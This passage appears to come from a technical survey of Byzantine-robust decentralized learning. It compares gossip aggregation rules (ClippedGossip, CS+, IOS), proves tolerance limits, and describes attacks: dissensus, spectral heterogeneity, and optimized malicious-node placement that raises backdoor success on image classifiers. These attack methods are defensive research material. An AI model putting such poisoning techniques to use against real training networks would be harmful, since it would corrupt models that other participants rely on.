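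| Network | γ | Limit on δ_max, one round | Limit on δ_max, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Example in the paper's discussion | 0.35 | 0.38% | 0.0012% |
| Grid with wrapped edges, 9 honest nodes | 0.131 | 0.054% | 0.00017% |
| Small-world graph, 10 honest nodes | 0.084 | 0.022% | 0.00007% |

He and colleagues conclude that clipped gossip "provably ensures robustness" with γ = 0.35 (the second row) and 10% attackers. If the 10% refers to malicious weight, it is 26 times the limit for one round and more than 8,000 times the limit for training, so their theorems do not support the claim. They note that sharper inequalities would improve the constants. For averaging without training, one such change lowers c to 4, which raises the limit at γ = 0.35 to only 0.77%. The theorems are more useful for understanding how tolerance depends on connectivity than for deciding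 whether a particular network is safe.

### Testing the ratio δ_max/γ²

He and colleagues tested this dependence on four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200, so the correct average was 100. Two malicious nodes, attached to the middle two honest ones, sent values that amplified the existing disagreement (the dissensus attack). They adjusted the edge weights to vary γ and to set δ_max to values from 5% to 50%.

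The median and the trimmed mean ended with large errors even when δ_max was low and γ relatively high. A trimmed mean that used edge weights did better, but not as well as ClippedGossip. The squared error of ClippedGossip rose almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², which accounted for it better than δ_max or 1/γ² alone.

However, the highest γ in this experiment was about 0.03. Even with δ_max at 5%, the ratio was at least 54, and the one-round bound only applies below 1/32, so every run was outside the proven range by a factor of 1,700 or more. The runs suggest that the ratio still predicts the error where the bound doesn't apply, and that the bound's constants are far too pessimistic. But the experiment used a single small graph on which only the weights changed, and the honest nodes used the ideal radius √(Sᵢ/δᵢ), which requires knowing who is honest.

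### Clipping against discarding

The main evidence that clipping keeps information flowing comes from an experiment on the graph of two groups joined by one edge, which He and colleagues call a dumbbell. Each group had ten nodes, none malicious. One group trained on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9, both for 900 rounds. The researchers then measured how well the first group's averaged model recognised all ten digits.

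They compared ClippedGossip with the geometric median, the trimmed mean and MOZI, a rule under which a node keeps the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then drops any whose model does worse than its own on a sample of the node's data. The three alternatives stayed at about 50% accuracy, roughly what a model can achieve by knowing five of the ten digits. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip. When both groups had all ten digits, the alternatives did well too.

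The node at each end of the connecting edge receives nine messages from its own group and only one from the other. Rules that discard outliers drop that one message. MOZI also rejects it on performance, since a model trained on 5 to 9 performs badly on a sample of 0 to 4.

He and colleagues also tried bucketing, in which a node randomly groups the messages it receives, here in pairs, and averages each group before applying the aggregation rule. This raised the trimmed mean above 50%, but still below ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained 1% and MOZI hardly changed.

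With two malicious nodes inside the groups, away from the connecting edge, ClippedGossip was again the only robust rule that brought the two sides together when their data differed. Another test used a ring of five honest nodes with similar data, one of which had three malicious neighbours and only two honest ones. ClippedGossip withstood the attack, while the trimmed mean and the geometric median failed. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clipping radius was only 0.1 and a node loses little by almost ignoring its neighbours when every node has representative data.

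These training tests were small. None had more than 20 honest nodes, the data were handwritten digits or small photographs from CIFAR-10, and He and colleagues report one run per setting.

### The problem of choosing a radius

The proven clipping radius √(Sᵢ/δᵢ) depends on a node's distances to its honest neighbours only and on the exact weight of its malicious ones. A node that knew both could ignore the malicious neighbours instead of clipping their messages. Three later papers raise this objection: *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024), *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), and a paper by Gaucher and colleagues.

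He and colleagues recommend an adaptive radius in practice. Each node sorts its neighbours by distance, keeps the nearest ones up to a total weight of 1 − δ_max, and sets τᵢ to the square root of their weighted sum of squared distances. In tests on a dumbbell network with five honest nodes and one malicious node in each group, the adaptive radius and fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 all performed well under three attacks.

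The proof does not cover the adaptive radius. He and colleagues describe this radius as generally a bit smaller than the proven one, but its formula lacks the division by δᵢ, so when δᵢ is 10% it is at most about a third as large. A smaller radius limits malicious messages more, but it also removes more of the honest ones. With the adaptive radius, the bound on that loss, Sᵢ/τᵢ, no longer shrinks as the malicious weight falls. Gaucher and colleagues tested ClippedGossip with an adaptive radius that restores the division, and they too note that no theory supports it.

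Yang and Ghaderi's solution is to remove messages before clipping. A node repeatedly drops its most distant neighbour, as long as the total weight dropped does not exceed δ_max, and gives that weight to its own value. It then clips the remaining messages with a radius of

τᵢ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / δ_max),

where the sum covers only the neighbours that remain. The node can compute this from an upper bound on δ_max. Yang and Ghaderi prove the same order of residual, δ_max ζ²/γ², under the same condition that δ_max is of order γ². The price is a weaker bound for each round, which depends on the most distant honest neighbour instead of a weighted average over all of them.

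Yang and Ghaderi tested the method on random graphs of 30 nodes, with each pair connected with probability 0.5. They divided a set of handwritten digits so that different nodes had different digits. With five malicious nodes and a neural network as the model, the method was 5% to 13% more accurate than ClippedGossip, depending on the attack. With ten malicious nodes, the advantage ranged from 4% to 35%. They do not report which radius they gave ClippedGossip, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from removing messages.

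Gaucher and colleagues keep all the messages and change the clipping radius. If every edge has weight 1 and a node has at most b malicious neighbours, they set the radius to the 2b-th largest distance among its neighbours. With b = 1 and distances of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40, the radius is 5, so the rule clips only the message at distance 40. Malicious nodes cannot inflate the radius, because at most b of the 2b most distant neighbours are malicious, and so at least b honest neighbours are at least as far away as the radius. This rule has a full proof under the much milder condition that 4b < μ2, where μ2 is the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. The same analysis applied to ClippedGossip's ideal radius requires 8b < μ2, so the computable rule has the better guarantee.

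Neither repair handles the dumbbell well once nodes have to allow for a malicious neighbour. Suppose the nodes in one group of ten hold 0, those in the other hold 100, and b = 1. The first group's node on the connecting edge has nine neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 100. The second-largest distance is 0, so Gaucher and colleagues' radius is 0 and the node's value never changes. If δ_max is at least the weight of the connecting edge, Yang and Ghaderi's method drops the 100, and He and colleagues' adaptive radius is also 0. ClippedGossip succeeded on the dumbbell with a fixed radius of 1 and no attackers, but a fixed radius has no guarantee under attack.

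The theory gives no guarantee for this dumbbell, because with every edge given weight 1, its μ2 is 0.17, far below the 4 required for a single malicious neighbour. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* lists both repairs' reliance on a highly connected graph as a limitation.

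## How many malicious neighbours a graph can bear

On the dumbbell graph, every robust rule so far either ignored the other group's data or had no guarantee under attack. He et al. prove that better rules cannot fully solve this, because one malicious node in the right place can stop any algorithm from finding the honest nodes' average on such a graph.

### Two cases that look the same

Call the two fully connected groups A and B, with n honest nodes each. One edge joins the groups, and a malicious node has one edge to A and another to B. Every honest node holds 0 or 1, and all the nodes in A hold 0. There are two cases:

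- B also holds 0, so the honest average is 0. The malicious node pretends to be the link to a third group, whose members all hold 1.
- B holds 1, so the honest average is 0.5. The malicious node pretends to be the link to a group whose members all hold 0.

In both cases A has two edges to the outside, one apparently leading to a group of zeros and the other to a group of ones. The nodes in A cannot detect which edge leads to the malicious node, so they must give the same answer in both cases. Any answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

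Larger groups do not reduce the error. With 100 nodes in each group, the malicious node controls two of the network's 9,903 edges, but the error is just as large.

The honest groups in this proof depend on a single edge, so μ2 is small compared with the malicious weight b, which is 1. The proof does not show how much better connected the honest nodes must be for an algorithm to succeed. Gaucher and colleagues express the required connectivity in terms of μ2 and b.

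### Robust summation

In ordinary gossip, a node adds up its weighted differences from its neighbours and moves by η times the sum. Gaucher and colleagues keep this update but replace the sum with a robust rule F:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − η F(wᵢⱼ, xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)),

where F takes the weights and differences of all the neighbours j. They work with differences because a robust average of the neighbours' parameters themselves gives a biased estimate of the overall mean on sparse graphs when nodes have different data.

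Ideally, F would return the sum over the honest neighbours only. Write zⱼ for the difference from neighbour j and wⱼ for its weight. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if

‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ b Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

for every set S of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most b, where both sums run over S. The set S stands for the honest neighbours. Since the node does not know who they are, the inequality must hold for every possible S. A smaller ρ means a more accurate rule. If all the honest neighbours hold the node's own value, the right-hand side is zero, so malicious neighbours cannot move the node at all. The ordinary sum fails this test because a malicious neighbour can make the left-hand side as large as it likes.

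The main guarantee applies when 2ρb is less than μ2, and the step size η is at most 1/μ_max, with both eigenvalues taken from the honest subgraph. In one round, the honest nodes' mean squared distance from their old average then shrinks at least by the factor

1 − η(μ2 − 2ρb).

Without malicious nodes this is the usual rate for gossip, 1 − ημ2. Each unit of malicious weight cancels 2ρ units of algebraic connectivity.

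The proof weighs how much gossip reduces disagreement against how much the errors in F can increase it. Let V be the sum of the honest nodes' squared distances from their average, and let D be the sum of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all honest edges. Since μ2 is the smallest possible ratio of D to V, D is at least μ2V.

1. Ordinary gossip on the honest subgraph reduces V by at least ηD.
2. Robust summation limits the squared error at each node. Adding these limits over all honest nodes counts every edge twice, so the total squared error is at most 2ρbD.
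3. An error does the most harm along the Fiedler vector, the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly. Even there, the errors add at most η · 2ρbD/μ2 to V.

V therefore falls by at least ηD(1 − 2ρb/μ2), and replacing D with μ2V gives the rate above. Gaucher and colleagues show that this rate still holds after accounting for the movement of the average.

The condition is linear in b because D appears on both sides of the comparison. The analysis of ClippedGossip compares the error with V instead. This overstates the error when neighbours already hold similar values, so its condition contains γ² rather than γ.

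### Three interchangeable groups

Gaucher and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. Their proof uses a network of three fully connected groups, C1, C2 and C3, with m nodes each. Every node also has edges to k nodes in each of the other two groups, and all edges have weight 1. One whole group is malicious, but the honest nodes do not know which.

Each honest node has k malicious neighbours, so b = k. Assigning 1 to the nodes in one honest group and −1 to those in the other gives a ratio of 4mk/2m = 2k, because each of the mk edges between the groups adds 4 to the numerator and the squares sum to 2m. No other assignment gives a lower ratio, so μ2 is exactly 2b.

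Suppose some algorithm always brought the honest nodes strictly closer to their average on this network. A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. If all honest nodes start with the same value, they must keep it, because their distance from the average is already zero.
2. Let C1 hold 0, while C2 reports 0 and C3 reports 100. If C3 is malicious, all honest nodes hold 0, so C1 must stay at 0. If C2 is malicious instead, C1 receives exactly the same messages, so it must stay at 0 in that case too. A group therefore never moves if one of the other groups reports the same value as its own.
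3. Now let C1 hold 0 and C2 hold 100, with C3 malicious. C3 behaves towards C1 like an honest group that holds 0, and towards C2 like one that holds 100. Neither honest group moves, so both remain 50 away from the average.

The argument holds for any m, even for algorithms that have access to the whole graph and store every message. With m = 1,000 and k = 2, no algorithm succeeds even though each honest node has 1,001 honest neighbours and only two malicious ones. Nearly all of those honest neighbours belong to the node's own group, so they cannot help it determine which of the other groups is honest.

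The last step requires C3 to send different values to C1 and C2. With digital signatures, C1 and C2 could forward C3's signed messages to each other and expose the contradiction. He et al. object that signature schemes need communication that grows with the square of the number of nodes, and need every node to have an identifier known to all the others.

A guarantee based only on μ2 and b must therefore require 2b < μ2. No robust summation can have ρ below 1, since its guarantee would break this limit. On a complete graph with H honest and B malicious nodes, μ2 is H and b is B, so the limit becomes H > 2B, which is the classical requirement that fewer than one third of the nodes are malicious.

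### Clipping at the 2b-th largest difference

The clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues from the previous section, which they call CS+ (CS for "clipped sum"), is a robust summation with ρ = 2. When every edge has weight 1, it clips at τ, the 2b-th largest distance.

Of the 2b most distant neighbours, at most b are malicious, so between b and 2b are honest. The malicious neighbours add an error of at most bτ, and clipping an honest difference of length ‖z‖ adds an error of ‖z‖ − τ. At least b honest differences are clipped, so the subtracted τ's cancel the bτ from the malicious neighbours, and the total error is at most the sum of the lengths of the clipped honest differences. There are at most 2b of these, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared error is at most 2b times the sum of their squared lengths.

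In the earlier example, with b = 1 and distances of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40, the rule counts the 40 as 5. If all the neighbours lie in the same direction, the clipped sum is 16. If the 40 is false, the honest sum is 11 and the squared error is 25, well below the permitted 2 × (1 + 4 + 9 + 25) = 78. If the 5 is false instead, the honest sum is 46 and the squared error is 900, which is still below the permitted 3,228.

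With ρ = 2, the guarantee requires **4b < μ2**, half the malicious weight that the general limit allows. The factor of two comes from cases in which all 2b clipped differences are honest. If exactly b of them were honest, ρ would be 1. A node that knew which neighbours were malicious could choose a clipping radius that achieves this, so clipping does not itself impose the stricter limit.

Dropping the b largest differences is less accurate than clipping, because for every malicious difference the node keeps, it drops an honest one at least as large. This gives ρ = 4. On a complete graph with equal weights, dropping is the same as an earlier method called nearest neighbour averaging.

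| Rule | Needs to know who is malicious | ρ | Condition | Malicious share on a complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with the best possible radius | Yes | 1 | 2b < μ2 | Below 1/3 |
| CS+ | No | 2 | 4b < μ2 | Below 1/5 |
| Dropping the b largest differences | No | 4 | 8b < μ2 | Below 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip with its ideal radius | Yes | 4 | 8b < μ2 | Below 1/9 |

On a complete graph of ten nodes, the CS+ guarantee covers one malicious node, while the general limit would allow three.

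Gaucher and colleagues (2025) leave open whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1, but point out that it is possible on the network of three groups. A node in C1 knows that its malicious neighbours are either all in C2 or all in C3, so it can pick out 2b neighbours of whom exactly b are malicious. Nodes in most networks do not have this kind of information. The same researchers later derived another robust averaging algorithm from the dual form of the optimization problem in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut, 2026). *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) applies robust summation to training with a server, which simulates one round of robust gossip among the workers before it combines their messages.

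Because the μ2 of the honest subgraph is at least the whole graph's μ2 minus b, a network designer can check that the whole graph has μ2 > 5b. Sparse graphs do badly on this test, as they do on the μ2 test for W-MSR, because every honest node needs at least about four honest neighbours for each malicious one that the network should tolerate. If nodes do not wait for late messages and update with messages of total weight up to b missing, the proven ρ doubles and CS+ requires the stricter condition 8b < μ2.

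### Comparison with ClippedGossip and IOS

The ClippedGossip theorem uses γ and δ_max, while the CS+ condition uses μ2 and b. If the edge weights come from a mixing matrix, μ2 is at least γ and b equals δ_max. CS+ then works whenever δ_max is below γ/4, whereas the one-round limit on δ_max for ClippedGossip is γ²/32.

At γ = 0.35, the limit rises from 0.38% to 8.75%, which is still slightly below the 10% that He and colleagues claimed. The general limit of μ2/2 does not rule out their figure, since it is at least 17.5% here.

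*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) introduced another earlier rule, the iterative outlier scissor (IOS), designed for sparse networks. A node computes the weighted average of its own model and the models it has received. It drops the received model furthest from this average, recomputes the average and repeats until it has dropped one model for each malicious neighbour it is assumed to have. It then takes the weighted average of the remaining models.

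Wu and colleagues prove that honest nodes reach agreement if the total weight a node may drop is below

a/(12 + 3a), where a = (1 − (1 − γ)²)/(8√N)

and N is the number of honest nodes. This limit shrinks as the network grows, even if γ stays the same. For the two networks on which He and colleagues tested ClippedGossip, the three conditions allow the following malicious weights:

| Network | γ | ClippedGossip, one round | IOS | CS+, one round |
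|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world graph, 10 honest nodes | 0.084 | 0.022% | 0.053% | 2.1% |
| Grid with wrapped edges, 9 honest nodes | 0.131 | 0.054% | 0.085% | 3.3% |

The difference is largest on big, well-connected networks. On a complete graph, the IOS condition requires about 9,200 honest nodes to allow one malicious node, compared with five for CS+. Gaucher and colleagues summarise the IOS condition more generously, as 8b√N ≤ μ2, but this still requires 64 honest nodes to allow one malicious node.

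IOS works far better in practice than its theory suggests. Wu and colleagues tested it on random graphs with 20 honest nodes, where each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.7, and it performed well with up to six malicious nodes. They also compared it with ClippedGossip, which used a fixed radius of 0.3, on a graph of two groups with ten honest nodes and two malicious ones. Each honest node had images of only one digit. When the malicious nodes sent the negative of the average honest model, IOS reached 92% accuracy and ClippedGossip 49%. When the malicious nodes made small changes designed to stay within the normal spread of honest messages, ClippedGossip did better, with 91% against 83%.

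### Graphs beyond the limit

The limit 2b < μ2 applies to guarantees that use no other information about the graph. Some algorithms still work on particular graphs where 2b is greater than μ2.

For example, suppose 100 nodes form a ring, each with edges to the two nearest nodes on either side, and one node is malicious. Then b is 1 and μ2 is only about 0.02, so 2b is about 100 times μ2. But the graph has connectivity 4, so if every node knows the graph, each honest node can learn the starting value of every other honest node by a majority vote over three separate paths.

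The node then has 100 values, at most one of which is false. It drops the highest and the lowest and averages the other 98. Its squared distance from the honest average is now at most about 1% of the honest nodes' original mean squared distance, wherever the malicious node is.

This algorithm assumes that the whole network contains only one malicious node, which is stronger than assuming b = 1. Like Safi and Dibaji's method, it is also impractical for large models. Still, it shows that a small μ2 does not by itself make the task impossible. Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the graph might give better limits for particular networks. They compare this with ordinary decentralized optimization, where the speed of the best algorithms depends on the spectral gap but the proven lower bounds depend on the graph's diameter.

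### Agreement on a wrong value

A guarantee for one round does not ensure a good result after many rounds. Suppose two groups of ten honest nodes start at 0 and 100, respectively, and each node has three neighbours in the other group. One malicious node is connected to all twenty. Here b is 1 and μ2 is 6, so CS+ meets its condition. The step size is 1/16.

In every round, the malicious node sends every other node a huge number. Each honest node clips this number to the current distance between the groups, but the clipped number still moves the node up a little.

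| Round | Lower group | Upper group | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 87.5 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 74.8 | 62.6 |
| Many | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The honest nodes all eventually agree on 66.7 instead of the correct average of 50. The clipping radius shrinks as their disagreement shrinks, so the malicious node has less influence each round, but nothing reverses the shifts it has already caused. In this example, the nodes still finish closer to the correct average than they started.

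Gaucher and colleagues prove a limit on the total shift. Let q be the ratio μ2/μ_max and let s be 2ρb/μ2, the fraction of the one-round limit that the malicious weight uses up. With a step size of 1/μ_max, the honest average never moves further than

√(qs) / (1 − √(1 − q(1 − s)))

times the honest nodes' root-mean-square distance from it at the start. Some algebra shows that this factor is below 1 exactly when s < q/4. For CS+, this means

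b < μ2²/(16 μ_max).

On a complete graph, the malicious share must then be below 1/17 instead of 1/5. The loss of tolerance is greater on sparse graphs, because μ2 is much smaller than μ_max. The condition again depends on the square of the connectivity measure, which the one-round analysis had removed. In the units of He and colleagues, a δ_max below γ²/32 is enough, compared with γ²/128 for ClippedGossip. The proven advantage of CS+ over ClippedGossip is therefore about fourfold over many rounds and much larger in a single round.

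For the two groups of ten, the bound allows the average to move by about 380, while the attack above moves it by less than 17. A cleverer attack might move it further, but the bound greatly overestimates the damage from this one.

In training, more rounds of gossip have a benefit that can outweigh the extra shift. Gaucher and colleagues combine their update with momentum, as He and colleagues do. With one round after each gradient step, the average squared gradient falls to a residual of order

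ζ²/(q²(1 − s)²),

where ζ² is the data heterogeneity. This residual does not vanish when b is zero, so the bound fails to distinguish a network with very few malicious nodes from one with none. If the nodes instead perform roughly 1/(q(1 − s)) rounds after each gradient step, ignoring logarithmic factors, the residual is of order

sζ²/(q(1 − s)²),

which does fall to zero with the malicious weight. The price is communication: with q = 0.01 and s = 0.5, each gradient step requires about 200 rounds of messages.

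## Attacks that exploit the graph

In the last example, the malicious node ignored the graph and sent every honest node the same huge number. An attacker who knows the graph can choose more effective messages, and may also be able to choose which nodes to control.

### Cancelling progress towards agreement

In the dissensus attack, which He and colleagues introduced, malicious nodes calculate how far a node's honest neighbours would move it in a round of plain gossip, and send it a value that cancels the move. Every malicious neighbour of node i sends

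xᵢ − ε Σₖ Wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ) / δᵢ,

where the sum covers the honest neighbours of i, and δᵢ is the total weight of the malicious ones. With ε = 1, node i stays exactly where it is. With a larger ε it moves away from its honest neighbours.

For example, suppose A, B and C in the ring of four hold 0, 30 and 60, and D is malicious. D sends −30 to A and 90 to C. A computes (0 + 30 − 30)/3 = 0 and C computes (60 + 30 + 90)/3 = 60, while B averages its own value with those of its two honest neighbours and stays at 30. The three nodes never get closer. With ε = 2, D sends −60 and 120, and A and C move apart to −10 and 70.

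The false messages in a dissensus attack can be hard to spot. He et al. compare them with those in the earlier zero-sum attack by Peng and Ling (2020), which makes the messages from a node's neighbours add up to zero. If A, B and C held 1,000, 1,030 and 1,060, D would send −1,030 to A in the zero-sum attack, but 970 in the dissensus attack.

He and colleagues state that dissensus has no effect on a complete graph under plain averaging, because the false contributions sum to zero over all honest nodes. That is true when a server does the averaging. If D were a fourth worker and sent the server the mean of its lies, the lies would cancel and everyone would receive the correct average. D also can't keep nodes apart on a complete graph if it has to send everyone the same value, since all the honest nodes then compute the same number.

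But the claim fails if D can send each neighbour a different value. On a complete graph of A, B, C and D with equal weights, D sends −90 to A, 30 to B and 150 to C, and again no honest node's value changes. He and colleagues prove only that the honest average stays at 30, which is true on any graph with mutual weights if ε is the same for every node.

A complete graph helps once nodes use a robust rule, because an attacker must send such extreme messages. With H honest nodes and one malicious node, a message that holds node i in place must be H times as far from xᵢ as the honest average is. Clipping greatly reduces that distance. On a dumbbell, the node at the end of the connecting edge may differ from only one honest neighbour. A malicious neighbour can cancel that difference by sending a message equally far from the node's own model in the opposite direction, so the node receives two outliers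 at the same distance.

He and colleagues also tried the attack in training, on a dumbbell whose two groups had different data. They attached malicious nodes inside both groups and raised δ_max while keeping γ fixed. ClippedGossip's accuracy fell as δ_max rose. At high values of δ_max, the average of all honest nodes' models was less accurate than the average of the models within either group, so the groups had settled on different models.

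### Pushing along the Fiedler vector

Gaucher and colleagues show that dissensus is the best attack for an attacker who looks only one round ahead. They treat each round as ordinary gossip on the honest subgraph plus a push on each honest node. For a small step size, the push that most increases the differences between honest neighbours in the next round points in the direction

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

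which is the dissensus direction. However, later rounds of gossip erase much of this push, since a pattern of disagreement with Laplacian eigenvalue μ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ every round. An attacker who looks many rounds ahead should push along the pattern that fades most slowly, the Fiedler vector. In their spectral heterogeneity attack, the direction is therefore

aᵢ = vᵢ Σₖ vₖxₖ,

where v is the Fiedler vector of the honest subgraph, scaled so that its squares sum to 1. The sum measures how far the honest nodes already disagree along v, and the attack increases that disagreement.

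The two triangles joined by a single edge show the difference. Suppose the nodes in one triangle hold 10, those in the other hold −10, and every honest node has a malicious neighbour.

| | Outer nodes, first triangle | Bridge node, first triangle | Bridge node, second triangle | Outer nodes, second triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Dissensus direction | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
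| Spectral heterogeneity direction | 11.1 | 6.2 | −6.2 | −11.1 |

Dissensus pushes only the two bridge nodes, because the others already have the same values as all their honest neighbours. Measured by squared length, 14% of that push lies along the Fiedler vector and 86% along the pattern that fades fastest. With a step size of 1/μ_max, the fast-fading part disappears after one more round. A push along the Fiedler vector still has 60% of its length after five rounds.

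The attacker needs to know the whole honest subgraph and the current model of every honest node, which the standard threat model allows. It also has to choose the size of the attack, because a trimming rule will drop messages that are too extreme. Gaucher and colleagues have the attackers search for the size that causes the largest error at each node separately. They warn that without this search, trimming can look much safer than it is, since a network that discards every malicious message behaves as if there were no attack.

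### Tests on two groups of 13

Gaucher and colleagues tested both attacks on an honest subgraph made of two complete groups of 13 nodes, with each node also connected to eight nodes in the other group. All edges had weight 1, so μ2 was 16. Each honest node had b malicious neighbours, with b between 1 and 11. For this graph, the proven guarantees cover b up to 3 for CS+ and b = 1 for dropping the b largest differences, but they don't cover any malicious neighbours for IOS. The limit for all algorithms applies from b = 8 on.

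In the averaging test, each node held five numbers. The first was centred on 5 in one group and on −5 in the other. The nodes ran 100 rounds, and Gaucher and colleagues repeated each setting with six random seeds. In the training test, the nodes trained for 300 steps to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each node had a different mix of digits.

Spectral heterogeneity did more damage in training than dissensus or ALIE ("a little is enough", an attack that hides small changes within the normal spread of honest models). It hurt ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that drops the b largest differences, but CS+ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues plot error and accuracy against b but do not state the weight at which each rule failed. They conclude that the rules broke down in the order their theory predicts, and that the dropping rule failed before the limit that applies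 to all algorithms.

The MNIST runs used a single seed, so small differences between rules could be due to chance. The graph was also dense, with every honest node connected to 20 of the other 25. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of many malicious neighbours than about weakly connected networks.

A smaller training test used CIFAR-10 photographs and two groups of eight, again with one seed. Under the two graph-based attacks, the training loss did not always affect accuracy on new images. So an attack can keep models apart without making each one much worse at its task.

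### The same number of malicious nodes in different places

As the ring of ten with two malicious nodes showed, the same number of malicious nodes can do more harm in some positions than in others. A graph with a bottleneck gives an attacker more to choose from. Take two complete groups of five, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5, joined by the edges A1–B1 and A2–B2. The μ2 of the whole graph is 0.63. Now let two nodes be malicious:

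| Malicious nodes | b | μ2 of the honest subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| A3 and B3 | 1 | 0.76 |
| A1 and B1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| A1 and B2 | 2 | 0 |

If A1 and B2 are malicious, each of the two connecting edges has a malicious node at one end, so the honest nodes split into two groups. Four of the 45 possible pairs of nodes split the network this way. An attacker who picks two nodes at random has a 9% chance of choosing one of these pairs, but an attacker who knows the graph can always choose one.

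The spectral gap of the whole network is the same in all these cases because it is calculated as if every edge were honest. Most of a network's connectivity can also depend on one node. For example, a ring of ten nodes with a hub joined to all of them has a μ2 of 1.38. Whether the malicious node is the hub or on the ring, each honest node has at most one malicious neighbour. If it is on the ring, the honest subgraph still has a μ2 of 1.12, but if it is the hub, only the ring remains, with a μ2 of 0.38.

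An operator can measure γ only for the whole network, but when He and colleagues give γ = 0.35 as an example of a reasonably well-connected network, they mean the honest subgraph. Measuring 0.35 for the whole network therefore does not show that their example applies. Gaucher and colleagues likewise note that the same network may meet their conditions when malicious nodes are well spread out and fail them when an attacker picks the positions. They leave open which nodes an attacker should choose.

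### Searching for the worst placement

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, take up that question. Testing every placement by training is hopeless: a network of 50 nodes has 2.1 million possible sets of five, and each would need several training runs. They instead score a placement by how much of the honest nodes' models comes from malicious nodes under plain gossip. The entry (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ of the mixing matrix multiplied by itself t times is the share of node j's value that has reached node i after t rounds. With H honest nodes and T rounds of training, the score, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence, is

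Φ = (1/H) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₜ (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the honest nodes, j over the malicious ones and t from 1 to T. The part for t = 1 is the average malicious weight across honest nodes, and the later parts add the influence that arrives through other nodes. On a line of five nodes with weights of 1/3 per edge and T = 2, a malicious node at the end scores 0.19 and one in the middle scores 0.33.

On any connected graph, the share (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ approaches 1/n for every pair of nodes. A good position therefore gives the attacker only a temporary advantage, which fades sooner when the network mixes faster. On a complete graph with equal weights, all positions score the same.

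Their search starts with a greedy stage that adds one node at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Choosing five nodes out of 50 this way takes 240 evaluations. A swap stage then exchanges a chosen node for an unchosen one whenever this raises the score, and stops when no single exchange helps. The resulting placement may not be the best possible, but on all six graphs they tried, its score was at the top of the range for 5,000 random placements.

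The graphs had 50 nodes with about four or five neighbours each. Five nodes were malicious, and the honest nodes trained on MNIST for 30 rounds with plain averaging. In one attack, the malicious nodes all added a large shift in the same direction to their models. In the other, they planted a backdoor by training on images with a small white square in the corner, labelled 0, so that honest models would learn to classify any digit with the square as 0. The table gives averages over five seeds, and the swap search produced the optimized placement.

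| Graph | Accuracy lost, random placement | Accuracy lost, optimized | Backdoor success, random placement | Backdoor success, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten complete groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Ten complete groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few hubs, many small nodes) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
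| Core of 10 and periphery of 40 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Nodes linked by physical distance | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

Placement mattered most where some nodes were much better connected than others, tripling the backdoor's success in the scale-free graph. In the first two graphs, most nodes occupy similar positions, and the differences in backdoor success were within the margin of error.

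Earlier studies chose nodes in simpler ways. Gabrielli and Tolomei cite Syros and colleagues, who chose nodes for backdoor attacks by measures such as the number of neighbours, and Bhattacharya and colleagues, who put malicious nodes on the hubs of scale-free graphs. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) compares random placement with placement based on centrality, distance between the attackers, or both. Its combined method, MaxSpAN-FL, spreads out the malicious nodes so that their areas of influence overlap little.

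Each of these shortcuts works only on some graphs. Picking the nodes with the most neighbours gave 49.6% backdoor success on the scale-free graph, not far below the 59.5% from optimized placement, but it did slightly worse than random placement on the graph based on physical distance. MaxSpAN-FL was the best backdoor method on the distance-based graph, at 46.0%, but reached only 34.3% on the scale-free one.

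### Placement against a defence

These results come from plain averaging, so they mainly show how false information spreads. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested one robust rule, BALANCE. Under this rule, a node accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close enough to the node's own, and the limit tightens as training goes on. They copied two networks of 20 nodes, four of them malicious, from the original evaluation of BALANCE and changed only which nodes were malicious. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring.

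This is good evidence that placing malicious nodes arbitrarily in a test can make a defence look much safer than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei did not test CS+, ClippedGossip or IOS, so the result does not show how those rules would fare. Those rules also assume a limit on the malicious weight around each honest node, which the search does not enforce. A placement that defeated CS+ by giving an honest node too many malicious neighbours would therefore not disprove its guarantee. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest adding such a limit to the search, which would make the test fairer.

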